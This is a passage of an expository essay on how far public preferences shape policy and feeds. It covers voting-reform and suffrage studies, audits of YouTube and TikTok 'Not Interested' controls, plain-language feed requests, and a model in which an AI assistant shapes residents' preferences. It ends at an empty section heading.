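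A legislator can learn from a call that somebody wants the bill enough to phone her, but not what most of the district wants. An organised minority could use calls to move her vote away from what the majority wants. The experiment is therefore evidence of influence by people who make calls or can persuade others to make them.

Extra votes change the law only when the result would otherwise be close. Suppose a call makes a legislator 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes, and all 100 members of a chamber receive one. A bill that would have had 45 votes can now expect 57 and will probably pass. A bill that would have had 30 votes will probably still fail, and one that would have had 60 would have passed anyway.

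### Changing whose votes count

Voting reforms change how much weight a group's wishes carry. Suppose a council's library budget is

*Y* = *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*,

where *A* is what poorer residents want, *B* is what everyone else wants and *w* is the weight the council gives to poorer residents. If *A* is $600,000, *B* is $400,000 and a reform raises *w* from 0.1 to 0.2, the budget rises from $420,000 to $440,000. In general, the reform changes the budget by the change in *w* multiplied by (*A* − *B*).

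The same reform would not change the budget if both groups wanted $400,000. Poorer residents would still gain influence, because a $100,000 change in what they want would now move the budget by $20,000 instead of $10,000. A study of voting reform can detect a gain in influence only where the new voters want something different from the old ones.

Brazil provides one of the best examples. Until the mid-1990s, voters had only written instructions and had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, although 23 percent of adults could not read or write a simple note. In São Paulo in 1998, there were 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Many people handed in ballots that were blank or that officials could not assign to a candidate. New electronic machines had a keypad like a telephone's, displayed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed a wrong number.

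In 1998 the government did not have enough machines for the whole country, so it gave them to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) compared places just above and just below this cutoff, which were otherwise alike. The machines raised the share of ballots that counted by about 12 percentage points, from 78 percent. They did not affect turnout, so the gain came from people who were already going to the polls. The gain was larger where more adults were illiterate. There was no difference at the cutoff in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines.

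State governments set much of health policy, so Fujiwara needed a different comparison to study spending. He used the share of each state's voters who lived above the cutoff. Those voters switched to machines in 1998 and the rest switched in 2002. His final estimate was that a complete switch raised the share of a state's budget spent on health by 3.4 percentage points. For two imaginary states, that implies the following increases:

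| Voters above the cutoff | Rise in health share after the 1998 election | Rise after the 2002 election |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |

If health spending grew faster in states with larger towns, the first state would have faster growth in both periods. In the real data, as in the table, the faster growth switched from one kind of state to the other. Another cause would have had to raise spending more in one kind of state after 1998 and in the other kind after 2002.

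The standard error of the 3.4-point estimate is 0.8, so the true figure is probably between about 2 and 5 points. The estimate amounts to a third more health spending over eight years. Total state spending did not clearly change, and most of the extra health money seems to have come from administration and planning. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share of babies with a low birth weight fell by about half a percentage point. More educated mothers, who were more likely to use private doctors, saw no such change.

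The study is strong evidence that policy responded to who could vote effectively. Poorer Brazilians gained influence without any change in what they wanted. The study does not establish whether policy changed because sitting politicians behaved differently or because new ones replaced them. Fujiwara found signs that left-wing parties gained seats, but the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

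*Women’s Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) applied similar reasoning to American women, whose choices seemed to favor child welfare more than men's did. States gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, so Miller could check whether spending and child mortality changed when each state's law did. Public health spending rose suddenly after the laws passed and paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Only deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent declined.

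The states did not choose at random when to give women the vote. A state that was becoming more concerned about children might have both given women the vote and spent more on health. Miller's earlier draft, *Women’s Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (2006), includes two checks that make this explanation less likely. Child mortality did not rise or fall unusually just before the laws. The effects were also no different in states where the Nineteenth Amendment forced women's suffrage. By then, 29 of the 48 states had extended at least some voting rights to women.

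Cascio and Washington (2014) studied the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which abolished the literacy tests that several southern states had used to keep Black people from registering. They compared places with larger and smaller Black populations, in states that had used the tests and in states that had not. Where the tests ended, state aid shifted towards places with more Black residents. The South was changing in other ways in those years, including through school desegregation, so the study relies heavily on the comparison with southern states that had no tests to separate the effect of ending the tests from those other changes.

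A group's influence can also change even when its members' voting rights stay the same. Courts sometimes order states to redraw their electoral districts, and *Court-mandated redistricting and disparities in infant mortality and deaths of despair* points out that a more diverse district may reduce the power of a single group, such as Black voters, and make the district's representative less attentive to that group's health needs.

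### Which link each design tests

The designs test different parts of the path from preferences to policy, and an effect of zero has a different innocent explanation in each.

| What changes | Link tested | Why the effect might be zero even if people have influence |
|---|---|---|
| Survey results sent to legislators | From knowledge of opinion to votes | Legislators already knew |
| Calls from constituents | From expressed wishes to votes | Legislators had already heard from many others |
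| Who can cast a valid vote | From a group's weight to policy | New and old voters wanted the same policy |
| A campaign that changes wishes | From wishes to policy | The campaign changed too few minds |

A positive effect at one link does not show that the others work. New Mexico's legislators responded to survey results that researchers had collected for them. In an ordinary year nobody sends legislators those results, and they may follow opinion much less closely.

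If officials use AI systems to summarise letters and comments from the public, the summary becomes another link between public preferences and outcomes. This link is unusually easy to test, because researchers can give the system two sets of letters that differ only in what the writers ask for and compare the summaries. In the notation of Bachmann and colleagues, they can set the stated preferences *P*₁ to *P*ₙ themselves, which nobody can do with an electorate. If the two summaries are nearly the same, officials who read only the summaries cannot respond to the difference. Even an accurate summary has no effect if officials ignore it, as most legislators in Kalla and Porter's study ignored the researchers' website.

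When an AI model stands in for survey respondents, researchers also need to test whether its answers change when real people change their minds. A model trained on 2024 surveys might match public opinion well at first but keep producing 2024 opinions for years.

### Larger changes and longer periods

Fujiwara warns that his estimates at the cutoff apply to municipalities with about 40,500 voters, and that elections in large cities may work differently. The Michigan result similarly can't be scaled up in proportion to the number of calls, since if one call raises support by 12 percentage points, ten can't raise it by 120. A legislator may take each call seriously when three constituents call in a week, but has good reason to suspect a campaign and discount them all when 3,000 calls arrive.

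The effects of a reform can also change over time. According to Fujiwara, Miller found that health-related spending rose by 36 percent in the year after women's suffrage and by 81 percent after five years. Yet Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that some of the early policy gains from suffrage were later reversed.

The Sheppard–Towner Act of 1921, which gave the federal Children's Bureau more than a million dollars a year, suggests how an early gain could fade. Congress passed it just after all American women had won the vote, before anyone knew how they would use it. One historian, quoted in Miller's draft, attributes the law mainly to politicians' fear that women would vote as a bloc. Under Nagel's definition, women had influence because Congress acted on what it thought they wanted. But that influence depended on a guess about how women would vote, which later elections could prove wrong.

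The effect on children also depended on what was known about disease when women got the vote. Bacteriologists had recently discovered how to prevent many childhood infections, so governments could save lives by teaching people to boil milk and wash their hands. Fifty years earlier, the same voters could have pushed just as hard for child health and saved far fewer children. To find out whether people were losing influence, researchers would have to repeat an experiment every few years on similar decisions and check each time whether officials could still do what people asked.

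## Whether user controls change what recommendation systems show

Recommendation systems, the software that chooses which videos or posts each person sees, are much easier to experiment on than legislatures. A researcher can open two accounts, ask for more cooking videos on one and fewer on the other, and record both feeds the same afternoon, without campaigning to change anyone's mind or waiting for an election.

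A test using accounts run by a program can measure whether a *user control*, a button or setting people use to tell the system what to show or stop showing, changes the feed. These accounts have no preferences, so the test starts from a stated wish. Only studies of real users can show whether people find the control and whether it lets them say what they mean.

### What a user could reach

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, asked what users could, at best, get a system to recommend. They call an item *reachable* for a user if she could get the system to recommend it by changing her ratings in some allowed way. The interface determines which changes are allowed. One service might let her revise old ratings, while another might let her react only to new suggestions.

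Suppose a service offers three films and scores each for action and comedy. An action film scores 10 for action and 0 for comedy, a comedy scores 0 and 10, and a comic thriller scores 4 and 4. The service uses a user's ratings to estimate how much she likes action (*a*) and comedy (*b*), neither of which can be negative. It then recommends the film with the highest total, where the totals are 10*a*, 10*b* and 4*a* + 4*b*. The service can never recommend the comic thriller, even to someone who would love it, because the larger of 10*a* and 10*b* is always at least 5*a* + 5*b*.

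Many real systems learn such scores from ratings and use far more than two per film. Dean and colleagues trained models of this type on 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. With 16 scores per film, their test confirmed that about 60 percent of the films were available to users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or more scores per film, the share was about 99 percent. The test can miss available films, so the true shares may be higher. The films that failed the test tended to have fewer and lower ratings. If the system never recommends a film, few people will rate it, which may keep it unavailable.

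A model that uses more scores per film does not always give users more control, because they may have to change more ratings to get different recommendations. When users could react to only five new films, models with fewer scores per film let them reach more of the catalogue.

Many systems also choose partly at random. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. The *maximum reachability* of item *i* for user *u* is

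*ρ*\*(*u*, *i*) = max P(the system recommends *i* to *u* after action *a*),

where the maximum runs over all the actions *a* open to her. They also define *lift*, which is this probability divided by the probability if she does nothing special.

Suppose the service usually recommends the film with the highest total, but sometimes picks one of the other two at random. The user's ratings currently give the action film the highest total.

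| How often the service picks at random | Highest chance of the comedy | Lift | Highest chance of the comic thriller | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 18 | 5% | 1 |
| 40% | 60% | 3 | 20% | 1 |

More random picks make her more likely to come across the comic thriller, but its lift stays at 1 because nothing she does affects its chances. The random picks also weaken her control over whether she gets the comedy. But lift can exaggerate control. If an item's chance rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the lift is 1,000, but she will still almost never see it.

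Like empowerment, maximum reachability describes what a person could do, even though she may not know how. Curmei and colleagues tested a model that recommends films similar to ones a user has rated. Rating the films the model would recommend next hardly helped users reach anything different, because those films resembled one another. Changing old ratings worked better. A user who only reacted to the system's suggestions could therefore keep seeing similar films even if she was able to reach others.

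Curmei and colleagues proved that, for a common type of model, a small alteration can make every item reachable without changing any predicted ratings, as long as users can change enough ratings and those ratings are varied enough.

### The buttons on YouTube

Calculating reachability usually requires access to the model, which platforms seldom give to outsiders. Outsiders can still use the controls and record what happens. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation published *Does this button work?*, which it called the largest experimental audit of YouTube by independent researchers. The study had 22,722 volunteers use a tool that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube. According to 9to5Google, what a click sent depended on the volunteer's group. In four groups it sent one of YouTube's own feedback signals, and in a control group it sent nothing.

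Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to groups. It counted a recommendation as bad if the video resembled one the volunteer had already rejected. Research assistants and a machine-learning model judged the resemblance.

| Signal sent by a click | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

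People whose clicks sent "Not interested" to YouTube got 89 bad recommendations for every 100 that similar people in the control group got. One volunteer rejected a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Within two months, YouTube had recommended the same video again, along with many others about people who had swallowed things they shouldn't have.

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants. According to DataEthics, 39.3 percent of them felt the controls had no effect on their recommendations. The experiment suggests they were slightly too pessimistic, since every button prevented some unwanted recommendations. But people never see the videos a button blocks, and they would probably struggle to tell 89 unwanted videos from 100.

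YouTube objected that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair criticism of how Mozilla counted. Someone who rejects the cookie dough video may be tired of that video, the channel, or medical disasters in general, and the click does not show which. "Don't recommend channel" could work as intended and still let through similar videos from other channels. However, YouTube's answer implies that people who want to avoid a whole topic have no control for doing so.

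Random assignment makes the comparison between buttons fair, but people who volunteer to study YouTube's recommendations may be more annoyed by them than typical users are. The percentages also describe YouTube as it was around 2022.

### Identical accounts on TikTok

Mozilla's volunteers all had different viewing histories. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, avoided this problem by cloning TikTok accounts. They ran the app on simulated phones, recorded the data that one account sent while it played videos, and sent equivalent data from new accounts so that TikTok registered the same history for each. In a test of the method, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and many more than accounts with no history.

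The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Each run had three phases of 200 videos:

- In the first phase, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through TikTok's main feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest.
- In the second phase, four clones of that account turned against the topic. Two skipped every video. The other two watched the videos on the topic but marked each one "Not Interested" afterwards.
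- In the third phase, one account from each pair carried on as before, and the other went back to watching the topic without objecting.

TikTok quickly showed accounts more videos that matched their interests. In the first phase of Kaplan and colleagues' cooking run, 44.5 percent of the videos were about cooking, compared with 8.5 percent for an account that skipped everything. Sports betting also reached 44.5 percent, from a baseline of 1.5 percent.

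They first ran a smaller experiment on cooking to measure the effect of changing behavior. Cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of what clones were shown if they kept watching them, 16 percent if they skipped them, and 4.75 percent if they used "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. Since the clones started with the same history, the differences estimate the effects of the actions. Skipping lowered the share by 14.5 percentage points and "Not Interested" lowered it by about 26, even though the clones using "Not Interested" had watched the videos before rejecting them.

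This effect is much larger than the one Mozilla found for a YouTube button with nearly the same name, but the difference doesn't show that TikTok is more responsive than YouTube. The TikTok accounts rejected every matching video they were shown, which few people would have the patience to do. The two studies also counted unwanted videos differently.

TikTok's button is also hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to see it. If one in ten people who wanted fewer cooking videos found the button and the others just skipped, the average share of cooking videos would be 14.9 percent, only slightly below the 16 percent from skipping alone. Even a button with a strong effect adds little to users' overall influence if few people know about it.

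The full experiment gave less uniform results. In the next table, content "returned" if the account that went back to watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Content returned after skipping | Content returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
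| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would see effects of the same size. Their accounts had only one interest and never replaced it with another, whereas a person who got bored of cooking might start watching gardening videos, which would give TikTok something else to show.

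### Whether the return is a failure

Kaplan and colleagues call the return of rejected content a "relapse". Whether it is a failure of control depends on why the person started watching again, and TikTok could receive the same data from people with different reasons. Someone who avoided cooking videos during a diet may be pleased to have them back, while someone trying to give up gambling, who watches a few betting videos on a bad night, may wish that TikTok had ignored those views.

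Each user has a *stated* preference, which they express by pressing a button or writing a request, and a *behavioural* preference, which the system infers from what they watch. A feed that brings back betting videos after a user has asked not to see them is responding to the behavioural preference. The influence formula therefore gives different answers depending on which preference the researcher changes and which she holds fixed.

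There is a good case for giving what people say priority over what they watch. Pressing "Not Interested" is a deliberate attempt to steer the feed, while people watch things for many reasons, including tiredness and disgust. If an instruction lapses whenever someone watches what they asked not to see, it is least useful to the people who need it most. But people also ask for things they don't really want, and a feed that took every request literally might fill up with documentaries that nobody finished. A reasonable compromise would be to treat an explicit rejection as binding until the person withdraws it, and to rely on behaviour for everything they haven't mentioned.

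The TikTok experiment does not fully show how long a rejection lasts. In the third phase, the accounts that kept using "Not Interested" also kept watching the videos first, so comparing them with their clones measures the effect of continuing to click. To measure the lasting effect of the earlier clicks, researchers would need another clone that had watched the topic throughout and never rejected it. Content returned in 5 of 15 runs after "Not Interested" and 11 of 15 after skipping, which suggests the clicks had some lasting effect. But with only 200 videos per account, the statistical test could have missed cases where less of the content returned.

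### How quickly audits go out of date

Such experiments are hard to repeat over the years. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat two earlier studies and needed about nine person-months. One study's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's code did not work. TikTok had changed its web pages and added many more advertisements and live streams. It also banned five of the researchers' automated accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards.

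In the earlier studies, following a creator affected recommendations most. Three years later, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer had the strongest effect, but they could not tell how much of the difference came from a new algorithm, new content or changes in the method. Their results for location also depended on how they measured similarity between feeds from different countries. Location seemed to matter a great deal when they compared how many hashtags the videos shared, but much less when they counted two videos as similar if a single hashtag matched.

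They also used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing history was almost exactly right, but most of the accounts' likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. A researcher who tested these buttons on the website might therefore conclude that the algorithm ignored the clicks, when TikTok had never recorded them. Kaplan and colleagues used the app, so this problem probably did not affect them.

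### Asking in plain language

Preference buttons can't convey why a user liked or disliked a post. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built a set of controls for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own feeds, and had ten people compare a simple version with two richer ones. The simple version offered preference buttons on each post. Seven of the ten found that it had inferred the wrong reason for their reaction to something. One wanted announcements of academic papers and got posts about neuroscience. Another had rejected a post because its source was not credible, not because of its topic. In Ashby's terms, the buttons had too little variety for the number of things people wanted to correct.

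The richer versions let people write requests in ordinary language and see the rules that resulted. Participants did not necessarily find these versions more tiring. Their trust depended more on whether they could check that a request had worked and fix it if it had not. In an earlier study with seven people, one participant saw a post in a language they could not read, guessed which source it came from and removed it. They gave up when nothing changed. Rules made in quick reaction can also build up, and someone later has to clear them out.

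Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a way to add written requests to an ordinary recommendation system. In simplified form, the score of an item is

score = predicted engagement + *w* × match with the request.

Suppose a recommender ranks videos by predicted engagement, which comes mainly from past behaviour, plus *w* times how well each video matches what the person says they want. If a betting video scores 0.9 for engagement and 0 for the match, and a gardening video scores 0.5 and 1, a request for gardening puts the gardening video first only when *w* exceeds 0.4. Platforms usually set such weights themselves, although Carroll and colleagues point out that they could easily let users choose.

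Researchers tested how far requests could move a feed by picking pairs of people from a film-rating dataset and trying to make one person's recommendations resemble the other's. A language model played the user and wrote the requests. Adding requests to filters for genre and decade removed roughly 30 to 45 percent of the difference that remained with the filters alone.

They then gave 19 users of the film site Letterboxd eight minutes with each version. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, and the ease of expressing what they wanted at 6.2 with requests and 3.2 without. They liked about the same share of the films either way. The results are encouraging, but the participants were film enthusiasts and the sessions were short. The study also used a version of the formula that combined rankings and set *w* at 0.995, so requests almost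 completely overrode past behaviour. A company that earns money from viewing time might choose a much lower weight.

### Controls that platforms have launched

Platforms themselves now offer similar controls. Instagram launched one called "Your Algorithm" on 10 December 2025 (Leib and Dunn, 2025, *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature*). Users can ask for more or less of any topic and add their own, according to Search Engine Land.

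Instagram's owner, Meta, has also described a more ambitious system in *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The system turns typed, spoken or tapped requests into a written profile of what each user wants. A language model scores how well posts match the profile, and the system removes any that score too low. It ranks the rest by combining the match with predicted engagement, and the weight on the match plays the same role as *w*. A request to see less of something can therefore take effect even if this weight is low, while a request to see more of something depends on it. The system may also add related interests to the profile, which can then include wishes the user never expressed.

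Xu and colleagues report that both the relevance of the feed and users' feelings about it improved in experiments on live traffic. The platform ran the experiments itself, so it could include far more people than an outside audit could. But these are closer to measures of congruence than of responsiveness. A test of responsiveness would have similar users make opposite requests and measure how far their feeds moved apart.

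*Curating your Feed* (Gauthier, 2026) is an independent trial that could show how learning about existing controls affects what ordinary users see. The registered study covers 1,000 to 5,000 American Instagram users aged 18 to 35. A random half learn to use two built-in tools, and about six weeks later the researchers compare what the two groups see. The registration gives an end date of December 2027 and reports no results.

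Some people who get the lesson will ignore it, and some who don't get it will find the tools on their own. Suppose half of the group with the lesson and a tenth of the group without it use the tools, and unwanted posts fall by 4 percentage points more in the group with the lesson. The estimated effect for people who started using the tools because of the lesson is then 4/(0.5 − 0.1), or 10 points. The 4-point difference is also useful because it measures how much influence people gain from learning that a control exists.

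### One feed and the whole platform

A user can control her own feed without having any influence over the platform. Suppose a video service lets each user choose from 20 topics and follows her choice exactly. The company writes the list, and all the users together may be unable to add a topic. Another service shows everybody the same ten videos, chosen by a vote of all its users. One person's vote almost never changes what she sees, but the users together decide which videos are shown. An audit that tested one account at a time would rate the first service far above the second.

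Many of the things people want from a platform also concern other people's feeds. A mother can clear betting videos from her own feed, but no button lets her clear them from her son's or his classmates' feeds. Pressing "Not Interested" also gives users no say in how much weight the button carries or whether YouTube should offer a way to block whole topics.

Users affect one another indirectly because recommendation systems learn from everybody's behaviour. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) measures this with *stability*, which is high if a user's recommendations change little when other users change their ratings. In its experiments, a standard model let users change their own recommendations more than a more complex neural network did, but it was less stable, so users were also more exposed to what others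 did. Low stability does not amount to collective control, since a seller can also exploit it by flooding a shop with duplicate listings.

Bluesky gives users a more direct way to affect what others see. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people can choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users. If enough people dislike how a feed ranks posts, somebody can write another and they can switch to it. This works only while Bluesky gives outside developers access, much as Pettit's walker depends on the doorkeeper. As with the benevolent ruler, the best evidence that users influence whether Bluesky keeps giving that access would come from a case where the company and most users disagreed.

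## How shaped preferences make responsiveness look high

Tests of user controls measure whether a feed follows a request, but not where the request came from. A video service could persuade people to want whatever costs it least to supply, then give them exactly what they ask for. Preferences are *endogenous* if they come partly from the system whose responsiveness is being measured. A system can respond strongly to such preferences even though the people who hold them have little influence.

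### A model with two cases

Suppose residents of many towns ask an AI assistant about local affairs. Each town has its own assistant, whose owner would like the library to have a budget of *T*. Let *P*₀ be the residents' *baseline preference*, the budget they would want without the assistant's influence. The preference they express is a weighted average,

*P* = (1 − λ)*P*₀ + λ*T*,

where λ runs from 0 for no influence to 1 for complete influence. If residents would have wanted $600,000, the owner favours $200,000 and λ is 0.5, they tell pollsters they want $400,000.

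In case A, every council spends 80 cents for each dollar residents say they want, so *Y* = 0.8*P*. Substituting for *P* gives

*Y* = 0.8(1 − λ)*P*₀ + 0.8λ*T*.

In case B, the councils ignore residents and spend what the owner favours, so *Y* = *T*. Budgets still correlate with what residents say they want, because *T* affects both. If *P*₀ and *T* are unrelated across towns and vary equally, the regression slope of *Y* on *P* is

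λ / ((1 − λ)² + λ²).

| λ | Case A: measured slope | Case A: effect of *P*₀ | Case A: effect of *T* | Case B: measured slope | Case B: effect of *P*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

In case A, the slope stays at 0.8 while the effect of what residents would have wanted falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Case B is worse because a researcher who measured the slope when λ was 0.25 and again when it was 0.75 would report that responsiveness had tripled, although residents had no effect on the budget at either time.

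Congruence is misleading here too. In the town where residents would have wanted $600,000 and the owner favours $200,000, a case B council spends $200,000. Without the assistant, that would be $400,000 less than residents wanted. With λ at 0.5, residents want $400,000, so the same budget is $200,000 less than they want.

### Why an experiment exposes only case B

Suppose researchers run a campaign that makes residents want $10,000 more for the library without changing the owner's wishes. In case B the budget stays the same, so the researchers learn that the slope of 1 was spurious. In case A the budget rises by $8,000, which agrees with the regression. The rise would be the same whatever the value of λ.

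The experiment fails in case A because an intervention on *P* overrides the assistant's influence, which is what the researchers need to detect.

Waiting longer would not correct the estimate. If the assistant kept shaping residents' preferences after the campaign, with λ at 0.75, the $10,000 increase might shrink to $2,500 and the budget would rise by only $2,000. Researchers would divide $2,000 by $2,500 and get 0.8 again.

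To detect case A, researchers need a change in *P*₀ or *T*. Suppose a new school opens and residents' baseline preference rises by $10,000. With λ at 0.75, the town's budget rises by $2,000. If the owner's favoured budget rises by $10,000 instead, the town's budget rises by $6,000, so the owner has three times as much influence as the residents. Nagel's definition works in this case if researchers apply it to the owner's preferences and measure the residents' preferences before the assistant has changed them.

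### Where wants come from

Lukes (2012) adds a third dimension of power to the first two, which are winning open disagreements and controlling the agenda. In the third, the powerful avoid conflict by getting others to want what suits the powerful. They may do this without intending to or even noticing. People may come to see their place in society as natural, or as good for them.

Lukes admits that this is hard to study, because when nobody objects, an observer cannot easily tell whether people have really agreed or whether power has produced their agreement. He also reports an objection from the anthropologist James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and other extreme forms of domination. Scott argued that people in these conditions mostly pretend to consent and voice their dissent in private. If so, their wishes are still *P*₀, and only what they say in public has moved towards *T*. A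 truly anonymous survey could reveal these hidden wishes, but if the wishes themselves had changed, it could not recover the original ones.

People's wants can also adapt without anyone trying to change them. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in the 1980s, the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him, even though someone who cared only about satisfying wants would see no loss in doing so. Elster asks why a society should judge its choices by people's wants if those wants adjust to what is possible.

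Adaptation of this kind can produce case B without an influencer. Suppose each town's library has a fixed endowment like Stillwater's, but the amounts differ, and residents move halfway from their baseline preference towards what their town's endowment pays. Residents of towns with larger endowments will then want larger budgets. Under the same assumptions as before, the slope is 1, although no resident can change any budget.

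Some adapted wants raise no concern. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love chess has lost nothing by caring less about running. Lukes takes a more troubling case from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in which Indian women depend on men, often suffer violence at home and may not feel wronged. Other people could change these women's situation but are less likely to do so because the women seem content.

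Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argues more broadly that markets and other economic institutions shape people's wants, which economists have mostly taken as given. These institutions affect how people see a choice, which motives a reward strengthens or weakens, which habits of dealing with others succeed, what tasks people spend their days doing, and how children learn. In one experiment he cites, less than four hours of assigned tasks changed participants' views on apparently unrelated subjects, including their values concerning the individual and society.

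The effect depends on the kind of exchange. A fruit seller and a customer barely know each other and have no reason to care about each other's character. A firm that employs someone for life has a reason to change what he wants, because no contract can specify how hard he will work, and it has the means to do so. An AI assistant that someone consults every day for years seems closer to the employer than to the fruit seller. Bowles finds most of the effects he lists plausible, but concedes that few have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

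If he is right, institutions have influenced every preference people have, so *P*₀ makes sense only in relation to a particular influence. A researcher can reasonably ask what residents would want if they had never used the assistant, but there is no answer to what they would want if they had grown up outside any society.

### Polls as a tool of persuasion

A politician can use a poll to learn which policy people want, or which words will make them accept the policy she has already chosen. Jacobs and Shapiro argue in *Politicians Don't Pander* that American politicians of the 1990s mostly did the second. They studied President Clinton's attempt to reform health care and Newt Gingrich's first Congress as Speaker of the House. In both cases, politicians' own goals and those of their allies drove policy, while polls and focus groups helped them choose the language and arguments to promote it.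 One consultant they quote said that neither legislators nor the White House used polls to change a policy, only "to reshape your argumentation".

Jacobs and Shapiro call this practice "crafted talk" and say it aims to simulate responsiveness. If it worked perfectly, policy would match opinion without politicians having conceded anything. This is case B, with politicians as the influencers. Counting how often officials consult polls would not help detect it, because officials need polls both to follow public opinion and to manipulate it.

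In practice, crafted talk often failed. Support for Clinton's health plan fell by about 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer. Jacobs and Shapiro think that it can change what people think of a specific proposal but seldom alters basic values, such as those behind support for Medicare. Opponents and journalists also respond to it. Crafted talk works better against a proposal than for one, because an opponent only has to make people uncertain.

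These failures are a reason to take measured responsiveness seriously, but the measure can still be too high when politicians succeed in shaping opinion. Jacobs and Shapiro found that policy increasingly departed from public opinion, which was visible only because politicians had failed to bring opinion into line. If crafted talk had succeeded, the same policies would have matched public opinion and a researcher would have counted them as responsive.

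Gilens counted the Iraq War as responsive policy, but the administration may have persuaded the public to support it. In Boston Review, Bartels traces support for the war to two false beliefs that the administration had encouraged: that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and that Saddam Hussein was involved in the 11 September 2001 attacks.

Whether this was case A or case B depends on what the administration would have done if it had failed to persuade the public. If it would have invaded anyway, public support made no difference. If it would have held back, the public could have stopped the invasion, but supported it based on beliefs that came partly from the administration. The polls and the decision to invade are consistent with either case.

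People are probably easier to persuade when they have not thought much about a subject. In a 2002 survey that Bartels cites, 40 percent of respondents said they had not thought about the 2001 tax cuts, which were worth trillions of dollars.

### Voters who follow their party

Politicians may not need clever arguments to change voters' views. In *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz compared citizens' views before and after campaigns, wars, disasters and economic booms and busts. Voters did judge politicians on performance. But even when an issue became prominent, they rarely switched to the politician who agreed with them about it. More often, they chose a politician first and then adopted that politician's views.

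Most surveys interview each person only once, so they cannot show whether people's opinions came before their support for a party or candidate. *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz 2009) used repeated interviews with the same people to re-examine four cases in which researchers believed that campaigns or news coverage had made voters give an issue more weight when judging politicians. Lenz found little sign of this. The campaigns and coverage had taught some people where the parties or candidates stood, and many of them then adopted their own side's position.

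A single poll in YouGov's *informed voters should see psychiatrists* gives weaker evidence than the repeated interviews. Among Americans who thought abortion should always be legal, 74 percent approved of how President Obama was handling the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14 percent of those who thought it should never be legal. Lenz argues that opinions on such different subjects could be so closely linked only if people were adjusting them to fit their vote. The link appeared only among the roughly 60 percent who knew where the parties stood on abortion. But people who know this probably follow politics closely, and they may hold consistent views for other reasons.

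They still do not show whether voters deferred to a politician or found her reasons persuasive. Broockman and Butler (2017) tested this in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* with eight Democratic state legislators, who sent constituents official letters on issues such as the minimum wage and marijuana. The researchers had surveyed the constituents beforehand, so each letter could take a position that its recipient did not already share.

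In the first experiment, one legislator wrote to a random half of 1,146 voters. A week later, recipients were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him on the issue his letter discussed. In the second, seven legislators sent letters with no position, with a position and hardly any justification, or with a position and extensive arguments. The letters with hardly any justification moved opinion by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree). The estimated effect of the letters with extensive arguments was smaller and not statistically significant. Voters who received a letter taking a position they had opposed did not think less of the legislator.

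The experiment changes how strongly people hear *T* and measures the effect on *P*, the link that a test of case A needs. It also shows how a slope between district opinion and legislators' votes can arise without any legislator changing a vote. If each legislator's letters move district opinion a little towards that legislator's position, districts and legislators will agree more. However, the effect of one letter after one week is small, and many voters who received letters did not answer the second survey. Legislators who write for years might have a larger effect, or people might stop reading their letters.

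### The case that opinion leads

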